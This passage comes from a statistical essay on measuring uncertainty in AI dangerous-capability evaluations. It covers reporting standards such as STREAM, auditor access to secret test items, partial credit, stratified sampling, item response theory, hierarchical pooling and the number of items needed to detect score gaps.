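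Two of the criteria cover the information a reader needs for the calculations in the earlier sections. Under the first, a developer must state how many different items the model attempted. If these were only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and how the developer chose the subset. Under the second, the developer must give a confidence interval with its level, or another measure of uncertainty such as a standard error. Full credit also requires the number of runs.

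The uncertainty criterion lets developers choose the measure of uncertainty and does not require them to state which error the interval covers. The paper's example of a good answer is a score of 47.3% from ten full runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another example for the same fictional model gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs, and 1.96 × 8.2/√10 is 5.1, almost exactly the half-width of that interval. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between runs on the same items. Including the chance involved in choosing the items for the paper's 48-item example test would widen it to nearly 10 points either way, if the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A developer could therefore earn full credit for an interval about half as wide as the one that matters for risk.

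STREAM lets developers leave hazardous details out of a published report without losing credit if the report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has received them, and if that party adds its own statement. The same rule covers methods that could help attackers get around a model's safeguards. Developers may also redact sensitive parts of the example item that STREAM requires, as long as readers can still judge how complex the task is.

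Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports that predate it, published in spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then settled disagreements with a third, and the companies could comment before publication. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included an example question, a full account of how the developer had got the model to perform at its best, or the results that would have changed its conclusions.

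All three reports used a version of the VCT, but they reported it differently. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, and it left out the human scores that the other two included. OpenAI tested o3 in an easier format with a single right answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 had not improved on o1, and a confidence interval around 59% would not have corrected that.

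Three reports are a small sample, and reporting has changed since. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 gives item counts for all four tests it uses to judge whether a model could help novices with biological weapons: 350, 108, 60 and 156. The text gives no margins of error or numbers of runs for these tests. On two of them, the best new model scored below GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggests that noise could be the reason. This is plausible for the 60-question test, where two scores near 85% from single runs would have to differ by about 13 points to be statistically significant if only the averages are compared. OpenAI gives no calculation for its suggestion, although elsewhere in the card it uses Fisher's exact test to decide which changes in disallowed content are more than noise.

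### Whether secrecy is worth the loss of verification

The hazard and the risk of leaks into training data are good reasons to keep test items from the public. Reed and colleagues suggest that details of prompts and tools might also be left out because they could help attackers or be commercially valuable.

The reasons for keeping a hazardous test secret do not apply to its statistics. The number of items, the number of runs, the two variances and the standard error of a paired gap reveal no biology or trade secrets and would not help anyone train a model on the test. Omitting them reduces a developer's credibility without improving security.

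The reasons for keeping test items secret are also weaker against an auditor than against the public. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and a leak can't be undone. But outsiders have already seen many of these tests. A consultancy wrote Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions and external experts graded the answers, so one vetted auditor who reads 15 of them in a locked room adds little risk. If items are too dangerous even for that, the test could be rerun on sealed hardware without anyone else reading them.

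Withholding test items from auditors is a large loss, because an auditor who has only her own items will miss all but very large errors in a reported score. This matters most for rule-out tests, where a falsely low score could lead to a model being released without the protections it needs. It is therefore easy to defend keeping the items secret from the public, but not from every independent auditor.

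The statement that STREAM requires from an independent party could provide much of this assurance, but if it only confirms that an institute has received the details, readers cannot tell whether anyone checked the score. A more useful statement would report, without revealing the text of any item, that the institute drew 15 of the 50 items at random after the developer had committed to its results, that both ran each item ten times, and that the institute's average was 2 points lower, with a 90% interval from 6 points higher to 10 points lower.

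## Getting more information from a few dozen items

Adding items is the most reliable way to narrow a confidence interval, but an evaluator who cannot add any can try to learn more from the few dozen she has. She can grade answers more finely, sample items more evenly, or fit a statistical model that also uses results from other AI models and other tests.

### Answer probabilities and partial credit

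When a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, the evaluator can score the item by the probability the model gives to the correct option. If that probability is 70%, the item scores 0.7. Miller shows that this removes run variance, because the score is the model's chance of answering correctly instead of one random draw from it. Under uniform difficulty, the error variance per item falls by two thirds, from 1/4 to 1/12, the same reduction that infinitely many reruns would give. On 50 items, the standard error of the domain score falls from 7.1 to 4.1 points, which matches a 150-item test with one run per item.

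The evaluator needs access to the model's answer probabilities. The model must also answer without reasoning first, because otherwise the probabilities would depend on the reasoning it happened to write. But a test that prevents reasoning would measure a weaker version of the model, which is a serious flaw when the test is meant to rule out a capability. The gain is also smaller for models whose answers vary less between runs. For GPT-4.1 on programming problems, where the variance is 0.188 between items and 0.055 between runs, removing all run variance would reduce the error variance by only 23%.

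Miller warns that lowering the temperature is no substitute for running each item several times, because it can turn variance between runs of the same item into variance between items, which more runs cannot reduce. In his true/false example, ten runs on each of 50 items give a standard error of 4.5 percentage points at the original temperature and 7.1 at temperature 0.

Partial credit suits answers with several parts. Suppose a grader marks four steps in each answer, and the model gets each step right independently with the same chance. One run then carries as much information as four pass/fail runs, and the standard error on 50 items falls from 7.1 to 5.0 points. But steps in one answer are rarely independent, because an early misunderstanding can make later steps wrong too. If the correlation between steps is 0.5, the standard error falls only to 6.1 points.

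*Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives a Bayesian interval for any weighted marking scheme, including pass/fail. The method treats each grade as a category and starts from a prior over the share of answers in each. Suppose 20 of 50 answers earn full marks, 20 earn half and 10 earn nothing, for a score of 60%. With a uniform prior, this kind of calculation gives an interval of about 49% to 69%. The same score from 30 passes and 20 failures gives a wider interval of about 46% to 72%.

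Partial credit also changes what the score means. A model that gets three of four steps right in every answer scores 75% but never gives a complete answer. If an attacker needs all four steps, the pass/fail score of 0% is a better measure of the present danger, while the 75% gives earlier warning that the model is close. On AISI's 32-step simulated network, counting completed steps would distinguish a model that stops at step 10 from one that stops at step 30, although both fail. A developer who switches to partial credit has to replace any danger threshold chosen for pass/fail scores.

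### Sampling by topic and difficulty

A random draw of 50 items from a large pool may by chance include 30 easy ones. Stratified sampling prevents this by sorting the pool into groups by topic, difficulty or both, and drawing a fixed number of items at random from each group in proportion to its share of the domain. Only the variation within groups then adds to the error.

Suppose test developers can sort their item pool perfectly into an easier half, where the model's chances of success range from 50% to 100%, and a harder half, where they range from 0% to 50%. The developers draw 25 items from each half to make a 50-item test. The chances within each half are spread half as widely as in the whole pool, so the item variance falls to a quarter of its value, from 1/12 to 1/48. The table shows the standard error in percentage points.

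| How the authors draw 50 items | One run | Ten runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 25 from each half | 6.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Stratifying helps little with single runs, where run-to-run noise dominates, but reduces the standard error by 39% with ten runs. Real difficulty ratings are less accurate than in this example. If the experts' sorting accounts for a quarter of the item variance instead of three quarters, the standard error with ten runs is 4.0 points. The evaluator also has to calculate the standard error group by group, because the ordinary formula ignores the grouping and gives an interval that is too wide.

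Test developers need a pool of items larger than the test and must know how much of the domain each group of items represents. In the example, the model averages 75% on the easier half and 25% on the harder half. If harder items make up 70% of the domain, the domain score is 40%, but a test split equally between easier and harder items would average 50% at any length.

An auditor who draws 15 of a developer's 50 items can stratify too. If one topic has only five items, a simple random draw has a 15% chance of including none of them. Drawing from each topic in proportion to its size guarantees her one or two of the five, and as long as she draws at random within topics, the developer still can't influence which items she picks.

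### Item response theory

Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. The input is a table of which models solved which items. The common two-parameter version gives the probability that a model solves an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the item. The discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The software searches for the values of θ, b and a that make the observed successes and failures most likely. An item that only strong models solve gets a high b, and a model that solves such items gets a high θ.

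An item reveals most about a model when a small change in ability would noticeably change the model's chance of solving it. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single result is P(1 − P). Dividing the squared slope by the variance gives the item's information about ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is largest when P is 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so total information has the same role here as the number of items in the ordinary formulas. The table uses a discrimination of 2.

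| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Items needed to match one at the model's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 14 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 101 |

The same figures apply in reverse to items that are too hard. Once every model passes an item, the evaluator learns almost nothing from it about which model is better. She also cannot estimate the item's difficulty, because any low enough value fits the results.

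Anthropic had this problem with the automated AI research tasks it once used as rule-out tests. Claude Opus 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but two of them, so Anthropic no longer treats the suite as evidence that the model falls short of its risk threshold. It also dropped CyberGym, a cyber benchmark, because the best models score at or near the maximum. Items that are too hard cause the same problem. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) ran four models ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On most tasks, a model either passed or failed every attempt.

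An evaluator who knew each item's difficulty could correct for drawing unusually easy or hard items. Under uniform difficulty, with equal discriminations and exactly known difficulties, the standard error on 50 items with one run each would fall from 7.1 to 5.8 points. Choosing only items at the model's own level would reduce it to 4.7. These gains assume that a single number describes each model's ability, which in practice means that the same items are hard for every model. A model that is strong on laboratory methods but weak on virology violates this assumption, so its true error is larger than the formula gives.

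An auditor cannot get more information from a published total by applying item response theory to it. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, every item has the same discrimination, and the number correct contains all the information in the results about ability. Two AI models that each solve 30 of the same 50 items get the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved.

The evaluator also needs results from many models to estimate the items' difficulties. With a discrimination of 2, four models and one run each, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 0.5, and an error of that size can change an estimated chance of success from 50% to 73%. Buran and Čadek point out in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that results often vary more between runs than simple right-or-wrong sampling predicts, especially for agents. When they added a parameter for this extra variation to a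 Rasch model, the model fitted the results of a mathematics competition and a tool-use benchmark much better. An evaluator who leaves out this parameter may get intervals that are too narrow.

### Pooling several small sets

A developer often has several short tests on related subjects. A hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that the model's true scores on these tests vary around a common average, and it moves each observed score towards that average. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and the movement shrinkage. The weight on a test's own score is

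weight = T² / (T² + SE²)

where T is the standard deviation of the true scores between tests and SE is the standard error of one test's score. The average gets the rest of the weight. A noisy score therefore moves further, and so does a score from a group of tests that supposedly differ little.

Suppose a model scores 45%, 50%, 55% and 90% on four tests of 20 items each. The average is 60%, and at that level each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The next table shows how pooling changes the 90% score.

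| Assumed spread of true scores (T) | Estimate for the fourth test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 61% | 5.9 points |
| 5 points | 65% | 6.7 points |
| 10 points | 74% | 8.4 points |
| 20 points | 83% | 10.0 points |
| No pooling | 90% | 11 points |

With an assumed spread of 10 points, pooling improves precision as much as adding 14 items to the fourth test would. But the estimates with the smallest standard errors are also the furthest from the model's actual score. If the danger threshold is 80%, the assumed spread determines whether the estimate falls above or below it. The four scores provide little information about the right spread, since they are compatible with any value from about 4 to 75 points.

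HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's software for fitting such models, is meant for cases with fewer than 20 results per test. In the first example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that makes a spread of more than about five points between domains unlikely for scores near 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The prior made little difference because the 1,257 coding results and 6,768 reasoning results outweighed it. The 95% interval for coding was 44% to 49%, almost the same as the ordinary formula gives. On the four 20-item tests above, however, the same prior would pull the 90% score down to just over 60%. A wider prior, which users can choose, is better for small tests.

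*HiBayES* also proposes a rule for showing that two models are equally capable, but the rule is unsafe on short tests. Under this rule, two models count as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model solves 150 of 300 items, giving an interval of 44% to 56%, and another solves 9 of 20, giving an interval of 26% to 66%. They would count as equivalent, although the true gap could be more than 15 points in either direction. An equivalence test with a stated margin would be inconclusive.

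*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used the HiBayES software to model results from two capture-the-flag cyber benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode CTF, with tasks grouped by benchmark. The analysis separated the effects of the AI model, temperature, prompt, tools and token use, which a plain average would mix together. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success, and Cybench was much harder for both AI models. Pooling helps least when tests differ this much. A HiBayES model with an extra layer for the subject area fitted the results slightly worse.

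*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were about a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. This is useful evidence, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, because a strong prior would keep it steady even if it were far from the truth.

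### Wide intervals from large data sets

Pooling much more data does not guarantee a precise answer. Anthropic uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one capability index, which is part of its evidence on automated AI research. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on 40 benchmarks (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on 67 benchmarks (157.3 to 165.4), a difference Anthropic calls statistically indistinguishable.

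If the two intervals are treated as independent, the smallest gap the index could reliably detect is about 9 points. Anthropic's best models have gained about 15 points a year since Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024), whose score is fixed at 130 to set the scale, so 9 points is roughly seven months of progress. Comparing the models on the benchmarks they share would probably detect smaller gaps.

The published intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and based the interval on the spread of the results. Any two refits share most of their data, so they differ less than refits on separate sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread between such refits is half the true standard error. If the index behaves similarly, the interval for Opus 5 should run from about 154 to 172.

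METR's estimates of time horizons become imprecise when few tasks are near a model's level. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%, much as item response theory does with difficulty. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours because only five of METR's 228 tasks last 16 hours or longer. If a model solved three of five such tasks, the exact interval for its success rate on them would be 15% to 95%. The shorter tasks cannot make up for this, since models with horizons of 10 and 50 hours would both solve nearly all the one-hour tasks. METR therefore needs more long tasks, which a better statistical model would not replace.

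### Assumptions an auditor cannot check

One objection to these models is that they replace sampling error, which anyone can calculate, with assumptions that nobody outside the developer can test. This is largely true for a small private set. If one model has attempted 50 items once each, an auditor cannot estimate how hard any item is, because a failure may be due to the item's difficulty or to bad luck. She also can't check whether one ability explains all the results, or whether the true scores on four tests differ by 5 points or 20.

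Luettgau and colleagues respond to the related objection that priors are subjective. They argue that researchers state their priors openly, so others can criticise them, and that results from earlier models often show which scores are plausible. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before the analysis to check that they look reasonable. These practices make the assumptions visible, but they do not give an auditor the data to test them. Earlier models are also a poor guide for judging whether a new model has made an unusual jump.

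The ordinary interval also makes assumptions. It treats the items as an independent random sample, and an analyst who ignores related tests in effect assumes they are uninformative. Arawjo's software uses only non-Bayesian methods, but he acknowledges that one of his own recommendations for intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods. Still, an auditor can recalculate the ordinary interval from two published numbers, and a developer has few ways to adjust it. A hierarchical model gives the developer many choices, some of which could move a dangerous score below the threshold.

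A developer who uses a pooling model should commit to the model and its priors before testing, publish the raw scores and ordinary intervals alongside the pooled ones, and show whether a wider prior changes the conclusion. In a rule-out test, an auditor should not accept a pooled score below the threshold when the raw score is above it, because shrinkage hides the isolated strengths that the test is meant to find. Stratified sampling is easier to defend because the random draw justifies the calculation. As long as the group shares are right, bad difficulty ratings widen the interval but don't bias the score.

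### How many items each method needs

Solving the formula for the minimum detectable difference for n gives the number of items a test needs:

n = 2.80² × (variance of the gap for one item) / (gap)²

The table applies it to gaps of 5, 10 and 20 points, with 80% power, a 5% false alarm rate and uniform difficulty. The paired rows assume a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success.

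| Method | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages only, one run | 1,570 | 393 | 99 |
| Averages only, ten runs | 628 | 157 | 40 |
| Averages only, ten runs, items from an easier and a harder half | 236 | 59 | 15 |
| Paired, one run | 1,309 | 328 | 82 |
| Paired, one run, four independent steps per answer | 524 | 131 | 33 |
| Paired, ten runs | 367 | 92 | 23 |
| Paired, answer probabilities | 262 | 66 | 17 |
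| Item response theory, one run, known difficulties, items at the models' level | 698 | 175 | 44 |

None of these methods would reliably detect a 5-point gap with 100 items. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 59 to 92 items if the evaluator has answer probabilities, or runs each item ten times and either pairs the results or stratifies the items well. The smallest counts are rough because the normal approximation is poor for so few items.

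The table has no row for hierarchical pooling because its benefit does not grow with the number of items on the test. If true scores vary between tests by 10 points, all the other tests together provide at most about as much information as 25 extra items. That could matter on a 20-item test but would make little difference on a 300-item test.

The required number of items rises when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each item. With GPT-4.1's variances, a paired comparison with ten runs needs 625, 157 and 40 items instead of 367, 92 and 23. The item response theory row is the least trustworthy. With ten runs per item, the same formula would require only 18 items to detect a 10-point gap, because it assumes that the models differ only in a single ability.
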